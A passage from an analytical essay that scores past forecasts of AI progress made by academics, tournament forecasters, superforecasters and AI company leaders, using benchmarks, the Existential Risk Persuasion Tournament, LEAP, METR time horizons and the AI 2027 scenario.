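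The date is twelve years later than the same survey's 50% date for machines doing every task better than people. This gap is less contradictory than the one between tasks and occupations, because a machine could be a better mathematician than anyone alive and still need years to solve a problem no one has solved. But it suggests that the respondents saw these problems as close to the last things a machine would manage.

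In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether the equations can break down and give infinite speeds. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. The Clay Institute will consider a prize only after the solution has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

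On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, claiming results on many other problems. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Todd's claim that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October is stronger than the evidence then allowed.

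If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes proof, the researchers' date was about 28 years too late. Even if the proof fails, the date could still turn out to be too late, because the question mentioned a Millennium problem only as an example. A correct solution to another famous, long-standing problem might count, and would be easier to confirm if the proof were written in Lean. We can't calculate a Brier score from a 50% date, because it doesn't give the researchers' probability of success by 2026. Still, a median of 2054 suggests they thought success within two years was unlikely.

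People who followed AI closely also didn't expect it. In 2025 Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". He had been more optimistic than most forecasters about AI's mathematical scores, but he says he expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

Experts disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 panel on which a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. The median doesn't show that some of them considered an early solution quite likely.

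The Putnam forecast and the 2054 date were probably both too late because of general advances in language models, especially training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Since the two errors share this likely cause, they count as little more than one.

### Universities and companies

The headline results of the AI Impacts surveys combine university and company researchers, since both publish at the conferences AI Impacts samples. A late average date therefore does not necessarily reflect the views of academics, and comparing it with a founder's public statements would not separate the effects of employment, seniority and willingness to speak in public.

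*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported that researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in about 30 years, and those with first degrees from North America in about 74. It found no clear link between forecasts and seniority or citation counts. This is some evidence against the idea that research careers gradually make people more cautious, since senior researchers should then have given later dates. However, 352 respondents is a small sample for such comparisons, and researchers might also become cautious in graduate school, before they are surveyed.

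The sample has probably become less representative of companies over time. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks it under-represents staff at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less in the six conferences and journals. These staff are also the most likely to have seen unreleased models. AI Impacts used lists of authors from 2023 for its December 2024 invitations, so anyone who had joined such a company and stopped publishing before 2023 would not have received one.

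## Forecasting tournaments compare academics, industry staff and professional forecasters, 2019 to 2026

When AI researchers predict that an advance will come later than it does, the cause could be caution in their institutions or a mistake that almost everyone made. Forecasting tournaments help to separate these explanations because the organisers ask different groups the same dated questions and score the answers by the same rule. Many of the questions were about events only a few years ahead, so their answers are already known.

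### The Metaculus questions of 2019

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions. Metaculus asked 111 questions, some about events six months away and others about events more than six years away. It offered prize money and combined the answers to each question into a single crowd forecast. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

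Each crowd forecast spread probability over a range of possible results, such as benchmark scores from 0 to 100%. To test for bias, Prieto checked how much of that probability lay below the true result. For an unbiased crowd, this share should be high as often as it is low. If it is usually high, the crowd tended to underestimate the results.

He found no overall bias across the 69 questions because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of AI papers. It also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though chance could explain that difference.

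Prieto doubted that all the questions measured AI progress. One concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another concerned the number of new papers in six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. The underestimate of benchmarks is therefore more informative than the overestimates. Research conservatism doesn't easily explain that underestimate, because anyone could take part, and the forecasters could win money and didn't have to please reviewers.

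The crowd was not very accurate on any of these subjects. Its average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, where spreading probability evenly over the permitted range scores 0. The crowd did about as well on questions with distant deadlines as on those with near ones, and having more forecasters made no difference.

Metaculus had run an earlier series in late 2019 and early 2020, with a mix of its top forecasters and AI safety specialists. They scored 1.77 on numerical questions. Their expertise may have helped, but only 11 such questions had been resolved, and the larger crowd answered different ones.

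### Steinhardt's contest, 2021 to 2023

Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting contest with Hypermind, a forecasting company that pays contestants for accuracy. The entrants underestimated progress on both the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. They expected the best score on MATH to rise from about 7% in mid-2021 to 13% a year later, but it rose to 50%.

The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific papers and web pages about mathematics, which Google published on the last day that counted. Steinhardt wrote in his review of the first year that a deadline one day earlier would have made a large difference. The forecast was still poor, but a single announcement can make a one-year forecast look good or terrible.

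The contest also had two benchmarks in computer vision. One tested whether programs could still recognise images altered to fool them. Progress on it was slower than the contestants expected, so they had not been too cautious about everything in AI.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concludes from the contest that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The evidence for the first year is thin, because Steinhardt had not collected machine-learning researchers' forecasts beforehand. He wrote that the forecasters had beaten his own predictions, and that he suspected they would have beaten the typical machine-learning researcher too.

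The forecasters' ranking changed in the second year. Sarma and colleagues report that Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasters were the furthest off and again underestimated progress. GPT-4 had scored 86% on MMLU by then.

One professor's improvement shows that an academic could make a large error, learn from it in public and forecast well a year later. The professional forecasters had seen the same error and adjusted less, but one case can't establish that academics forecast better than professionals.

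### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

The largest comparison of specialists with professional forecasters was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a forum post, reverses the two figures, but the institute is more likely to be right because it recruited the participants.

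Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people more accurate. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's mind much in four months.

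By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives each group's average probabilities for four AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

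| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each row as a yes-or-no event, the experts' probabilities give a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82. Both are worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But better language models caused all four outcomes, so the four misses count as little more than one, and a single surprise is not extraordinary even at the superforecasters' 10%.

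The experts underestimated AI, which is consistent with blaming research conservatism. But the outsiders underestimated it more, after months of discussion in which they could read the experts' arguments, and this counts against that explanation. The tournament grouped people by expertise rather than employer, so its results for experts don't show how academics alone performed.

The climate questions make it doubtful that the experts did better on AI because they understood it better. Both groups were much too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off:

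| Result for 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide that machines captured directly from the air, in tonnes | 600,000 | 320,000 | 10,000 |

In both fields the experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The pattern fits the idea that people choose a field partly because they are optimistic about it, which would make experts look well informed if their field happened to advance quickly.

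Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. A participant with that score would rank in roughly the bottom 3% of the field.

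Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The rules might have done much worse on questions about AI alone.

The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Taking the median helps cancel errors when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't correct a mistake that most people make in the same direction, as they did with language models.

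The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. It had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term views to trust. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

### FrontierMath and the mathematicians

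After language models had mastered the MATH benchmark, the research organisation Epoch AI asked mathematicians to write much harder problems. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems with answers that a computer can check. The problems can take a specialist hours or days to solve, and the best models solved about 2% of them.

Epoch showed problems to several leading mathematicians. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, said he thought the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, of Cambridge, said that getting even one right was well beyond what AI could do at the time. Both have won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

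Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. This result called for caution because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of it. Epoch also measured only about 10% when it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released the following April. But the best score had passed 40% by the end of 2025.

Epoch had meanwhile added a still harder section, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the best score from 19% to 31%, or 15 of 48 problems. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 problems. The model solved 18% of those and 50% of the 20 that Epoch withheld, so access does not seem to have inflated the result.

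In September 2026 Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. That was less than two years after Tao's remark, so his forecast was too late on any ordinary reading of "several years". He gave no probability, and "resist" could mean various things, but the forecast still failed because the model solved nearly all of an even harder set.

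As experts in mathematics rather than AI, Tao and Gowers could judge how much a person would need to know to solve one of the problems, but their expertise gave them little help in predicting how quickly training would improve a model.

People who followed the systems did better over the next year. At the end of 2024 the newsletter AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for no more than five years, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

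| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
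| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, although many respondents would have known about o3 when they made it. They overestimated SWE-bench scores, which puzzled Epoch's analyst because scores at that stage usually rise quickly towards the maximum. A later audit may explain the shortfall. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model could be better than its score of 81% suggests.

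The error about revenue was more serious. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, starting from a figure that was already out of date. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. These respondents were among the most optimistic forecasters, yet they underestimated revenue and also overestimated public concern.

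Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who gave later dates. A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores correctly and still misjudge their significance.

### Ranges that were too narrow

Forecasters can also be overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, invited visitors to his website to give ranges for future developments in AI, and later found that too many results fell outside those ranges. A range that is too narrow can miss on either side, so this error is separate from optimism or pessimism.

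Carlini's participants chose to take part, so they can't represent any profession, but Prieto found something similar in the Metaculus tournament. When the true result was below the crowd's median, it was usually also below the crowd's 10th percentile, meaning the crowd had given a result that low only a 10% chance. If the crowd were well calibrated, only one in five of the results below its median would be that low. These results were not near misses caused by an announcement a day too late.

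The remedy is to give wider ranges, but these make a forecast less useful to anyone who has to plan and sound less impressive in an interview. A professor who wants to seem careful might also put too little probability on surprising progress, and so give a narrow range around a modest number.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger and longer exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Not everyone answers each month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists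 and 57 people from industry.

This is the most direct test so far of whether universities make people cautious. If they do, computer scientists should expect slower progress than people in companies. Murphy and her colleagues found no systematic difference. Of 408 pairwise comparisons between the four expert groups on questions about AI progress, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Forecasts varied far more within each profession than between professions.

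The institute plans to compare the groups' accuracy as questions come due. It is unlikely to find a large gap between professors and industry staff in general, because their forecasts are nearly the same and so will receive nearly the same scores whatever happens.

The panel is less informative about the companies that build the most advanced systems. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and 41 of the computer scientists are professors, so a comparison of these two groups would detect only a large difference. Staff with the most private knowledge may also be the least free to reveal it in a survey.

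Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited more directly from those companies for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They asked economists, staff of the organisations behind the leading models, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. Differences between the groups were again small compared with those within them. The median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5%. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but company staff expected less dramatic economic change than one might suppose from their leaders' speeches.

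Superforecasters' forecasts were also close to those of the LEAP experts, though where the two groups differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The public expected less than either group. For instance, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%.

The expert forecast for FrontierMath has almost certainly failed already. It covered Tiers 1 to 3, so GPT-6 Astra's result on Tier 4 doesn't strictly settle it, but a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems should solve three-quarters of the easier ones. Changes to the benchmark complicate the comparison, because the panel made its forecast before Epoch corrected many faulty questions. Epoch's June 2026 update, which included *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

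One early LEAP result needed correcting for another reason. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked whether panel members would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. It first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance that progress would be rapid, but the figure was a prediction of what panel members would say. After readers objected, the institute revised its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

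### Why the programming scores disagree

LiveCodeBench Pro sorts programming competition problems by difficulty. When Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced it in June, no model could solve any of the hard problems. In November and December of that year, the LEAP experts' median forecast for the best score on hard problems was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030.

Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Progress expected to take five years had apparently happened within weeks. But Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on LiveCodeBench Pro 25Q1*, a page that collects results, appears to list a top score of only 5.9% on hard problems, seemingly for the same model.

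The two figures probably differ because they come from different sets of problems. The benchmark has a new set every quarter, and the 33% is for the third quarter of 2025, while Wizwand's page covers the first. According to a reader's comment on the institute's article, the later set had only 15 hard problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The scores on Wizwand's page would fit a set of about 135 problems.

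Five correct answers out of 15 could plausibly come from a model that solves anywhere between about 12% and 62% of such problems. A model with a true success rate of 6% would hardly ever get that many, so the later set was probably easier as well as smaller.

The institute says its question will resolve at 33% or higher, because the record stands even if later scores are lower. By that rule, the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was far too low, though on the first-quarter problems it would still have looked too high. The experts probably did underestimate progress, but by much less than the gap between 33% and 14% suggests.

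### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks progress using a model's 80% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, LEAP told its panel that the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours.

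On 8 May, three days before the survey ended, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was above the public's figure and, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes, nearly reached the experts' and superforecasters' figures with more than seven months left.

The panel's longer forecasts also look late. The median expert gave an even chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so the horizon would reach eight hours in late 2026 if that trend continued.

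The trend could slow, but if it doesn't, METR may be unable to confirm that. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos had already reached 16 hours at the easier standard of 50% success.

On this question the superforecasters were bolder than the experts, the reverse of 2022. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, they also expected it slightly earlier, in 2047 rather than 2050. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts. Their caution in 2022 evidently wasn't a fixed habit, and they may have needed more evidence because they started with less knowledge of the field.

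## The record of founders and laboratory heads, 2015 to 2026

Heads of AI companies make their forecasts in interviews, on conference stages and in calls with investors, and seldom in forecasting tournaments. Many of these forecasts are too vague to score, but some include dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events.

### Driverless cars

In the second half of the 2010s, executives made unusually specific forecasts about when people would ride in cars without drivers.

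| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver at the end of 2017 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | Ride services using cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | People drove nearly all Lyft passengers in 2021 |
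| General Motors | November 2017 | Driverless taxis at large scale in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch, and the company stopped funding the taxis in December 2024 |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |
| Elon Musk | July 2025 | Tesla ride service for about half the American population by the end of 2025 | Tesla served parts of Texas and California, with employees in the cars |

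All six forecasts were too early. The technology arrived later, mostly from another company and on a much smaller scale. Waymo, which began as a Google project, opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, while Lyft alone provides well over ten million. Tesla began to carry some passengers without an employee in the car in January 2026, eight years after the deadline Musk had set in 2015, but the service covered only part of Austin and was still far from complete autonomy.

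A commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* complains that Musk has put full autonomy about a year away nearly every year since 2015. These misses share a cause, so they shouldn't count as ten separate errors. But someone who keeps predicting the same short wait after repeated misses has not learned much from them. Musk controlled Tesla's budget and engineers throughout, but that did not make his dates accurate.

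Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, also founded companies, including the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He thought the carmakers' dates were far too early. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. Most were predictions that something would not happen before a given year. For instance, he expected that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area.

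Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024. Its cars sometimes stop a short walk from the requested address, so a strict judge could say that passengers don't have a completely free choice of where to stop. On an ordinary reading, the date Brooks forecast was about eight years too late.

He did better on the course of AI research. In the same list, he predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on a "next big thing" after deep learning (neural networks with many layers), and he thought that papers on it already existed. He later counted ChatGPT and similar systems as fulfilling this prediction, since their design dates from a 2017 paper. That verdict is generous, because these systems are themselves a form of deep learning.

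A prediction that something will happen no earlier than a certain year is wrong only if it happens before that year. Brooks's list therefore tends to look good at each annual review, much as a list of optimists' missed deadlines tends to make optimists look bad.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. He was an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and also worked for Google, so his forecast counts as both an academic and an industry one.

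Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed over 400, 55% more than in 2016. According to Deena Mousa in the magazine *Works in Progress*, American radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's prediction as missed.

That verdict is right about deployment, but Hinton's case was stronger on capability. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues, most of them at Google, reported in *Nature* that their program had beaten six radiologists at finding breast cancer in a sample of 500 mammograms. Such a program does only one task, while a radiologist also has to notice other abnormalities, compare the image with the patient's history and advise other doctors on treatment. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken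 too broadly in 2016, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton's advice about training, however, depended on what hospitals would need. A new American radiologist spends about five years in specialist training after medical school, so a country that had followed the advice in 2016 would have been short of radiologists by the early 2020s. Before 2012, Hinton had judged neural networks better than almost anyone in computer vision, but this did not help him judge how hospitals would use them.

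### Whose code counts

In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. He did not say whose code he meant, and whether the forecast was right depends partly on that.

jessicata, in *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual collection on the forum LessWrong, judged the 90% forecast "false in the relevant sense". Counting lines of code around the world would be meaningless, because anyone can write a short program that generates millions of useless lines. jessicata preferred to count code that large technology companies had accepted into their products. A reader pointed out that Amodei had been discussing jobs, so he probably meant something like economically useful code.

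The latest deadline was September 2025. The available figures give different answers for different groups:

| Whose code | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | In October 2025 Amodei said the forecast had come true inside the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of merged code at over 80% in May 2026 | Probably a little too early |
| Google's | In October 2025 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated nearly half of the company's code | Too early |
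| Everyone's | Nobody has a reliable count | Almost certainly too early |

Merged code is code that a company has accepted into its main codebase. "Over 80%" could mean 90%, but Anthropic would probably have announced the higher figure if it could. Anthropic also reports that the share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so it rose by about 80 percentage points in some fifteen months. Anyone who dismissed Amodei's forecast as absurd missed the direction and most of the size of the change, at least at one company.

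The forecast's success at Anthropic is also the weakest evidence of Amodei's foresight, because he could encourage his programmers to use Claude and many of them were building it. His forecast looks less accurate for Google, even though Google had its own models and plenty of reason to use them.

### Agents and small discoveries

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produced. An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, for example by using a web browser or editing files. AI Forecast Ledger counts this forecast as another miss.

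For general office work, that seems fair. In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent that could book a trip online, but Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) observe in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that such assistants struggled to find many regular users. Programmers took to agents much faster. By September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code had annualized revenue of over $500 million, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. On a generous reading, agents had joined one profession. Altman also wrote "may", so his forecast is hard to refute and deserves little credit if it came true.

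Other forecasts from the laboratories came true on time, at least by lenient standards. In 2025 OpenAI said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026. The mathematical manuscripts it published in October 2026 bear out that modest forecast if even a few are both new and correct. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast that models could work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. By METR's measure, Claude Mythos met that standard in time if success on half the tasks is enough. It fell well short at 80% success, so the forecast failed for anyone who needs reliable work.

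Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics, and notes that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". There is no agreed test for a "world-class mathematician", but by autumn 2026 Schmidt's view looked much closer to the truth than Marcus's.

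### Dates for machines that outdo people

The leaders' boldest forecasts concern machines that are better than people at nearly everything. Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. jessicata judges this mostly false, but notes that systems with very uneven abilities are hard to compare with a person. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would otherwise come "next year for sure". The new deadline is the end of 2026, so the predicted event was still about a year away, as it had been in his repeated forecasts about his cars.

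Amodei's dates have moved less regularly. The commenter who complained about Musk recalls that in 2023 Amodei expected something much like AGI within two or three years, and that he gave a similar estimate about twenty months later. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him at Davos in January 2025 as expecting systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In March 2025 Anthropic advised the American government that "powerful AI" would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* says Anthropic is apparently the only AI company with an official date, and is sceptical that it will be met.

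Anthropic did at least say what it meant. Its powerful AI would have these abilities:

- It would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually in most disciplines.
- It could use any of the computer interfaces that people use for digital work.
- It could reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks.
- It could interact with the physical world.

A reader of jessicata's collection points out that the standard in Anthropic's forecast is lower than it sounds. Anthropic predicted that AI could do work that would take a Nobel Prize winner hours, days or perhaps weeks, whereas prize-winning discoveries usually take years. But the forecast covers most disciplines, so a model that excelled only at mathematics and programming would not meet it.

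Altman has been vaguer. In February 2025 he wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, a claim too imprecise to score. Gizmodo reports that he also made a more specific forecast, that AGI will probably arrive before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029.

Many researchers considered such claims marketing, according to Fortune (2025). They had some reason to, because company leaders benefit when investors have high expectations. A month earlier, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) had pointed to embarrassing mistakes that systems still made, such as miscounting repeated letters in long words. That evidence became outdated. In 2023 jessicata had proposed a puzzle that asked for twenty words with an exact pattern of repetitions, and had expected that AI would still be unable to solve some similar puzzle, easy for people,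 in 2025. By January 2026, according to a reader, two leading models solved the original puzzle at the first attempt. The sceptics were right that AGI had not arrived, but they had chosen poor examples of what would hold it back.

A forecast that failed can still be closer to events than one whose deadline has not passed. Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his forecast scores 0.36 on the Brier scale, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. But OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, nine months after his deadline. If mathematicians accept the proof, Todd's 7% will score 0.86, much worse than McLau's forecast.

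### AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its main authors, had worked at OpenAI until 2024. Many people regarded the scenario as the extreme version of what company leaders were saying, though it did not come from a company leader. It also contains numbers that can be checked.

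In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened. They calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule. They put the overall pace at about 65%, then revised it to about 75% in July 2026 after a preliminary look at newer data. At 65%, a development that the scenario put twelve months away would take about eighteen months, and at 75% it would take sixteen.

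The results differed by subject:

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| When a leading company would be worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The programming score mattered because automated programming drives everything else in the scenario. But the forecasters Epoch AI surveyed had also been too optimistic about this benchmark, and many of its tests were faulty. Newer financial data are more favourable to the scenario. Todd notes that the scenario predicted annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. A commenter at Second Thoughts, apparently one of the scenario's graders, says company valuations are now roughly on schedule too.

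The 65% figure also depends on how the graders averaged. According to the footnotes to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over subjects instead, which gave a less flattering figure, because they thought computing power showed less about how capable AI was becoming than other measures did.

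Measured by METR's time horizons, AI had progressed at 104% of the pace of a central path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace of the originally published curve, which contained an error. A reader who used the published curve would have concluded that progress was well behind schedule.

None of this tests the claim for which AI 2027 is famous, a rapid climb from automated programming to superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that climb would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that slower growth in computing power and staff would delay it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own median dates for automated programming were 2029 and the early 2030s. Even in April 2025, the scenario described a course of events that its authors thought especially likely, but their median dates were later. So if 2027 passes without those events,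 the scenario will have failed, but its authors' full forecasts may not have.

In November 2026 Naam made a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR's tasks need answers that a computer can mark, so they tend to be tidier than ordinary work. He used data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI for real research, and found that the tasks models reliably complete there are much shorter than AI 2027 or METR's chart would suggest. At OpenAI this gap widened between June and October. He said little about Anthropic, which had not released comparable data. If he is right, a score of 65% or 75% exaggerates how closely the world has followed the scenario, because much of the score comes from benchmarks and financial measures.

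### Who came closest

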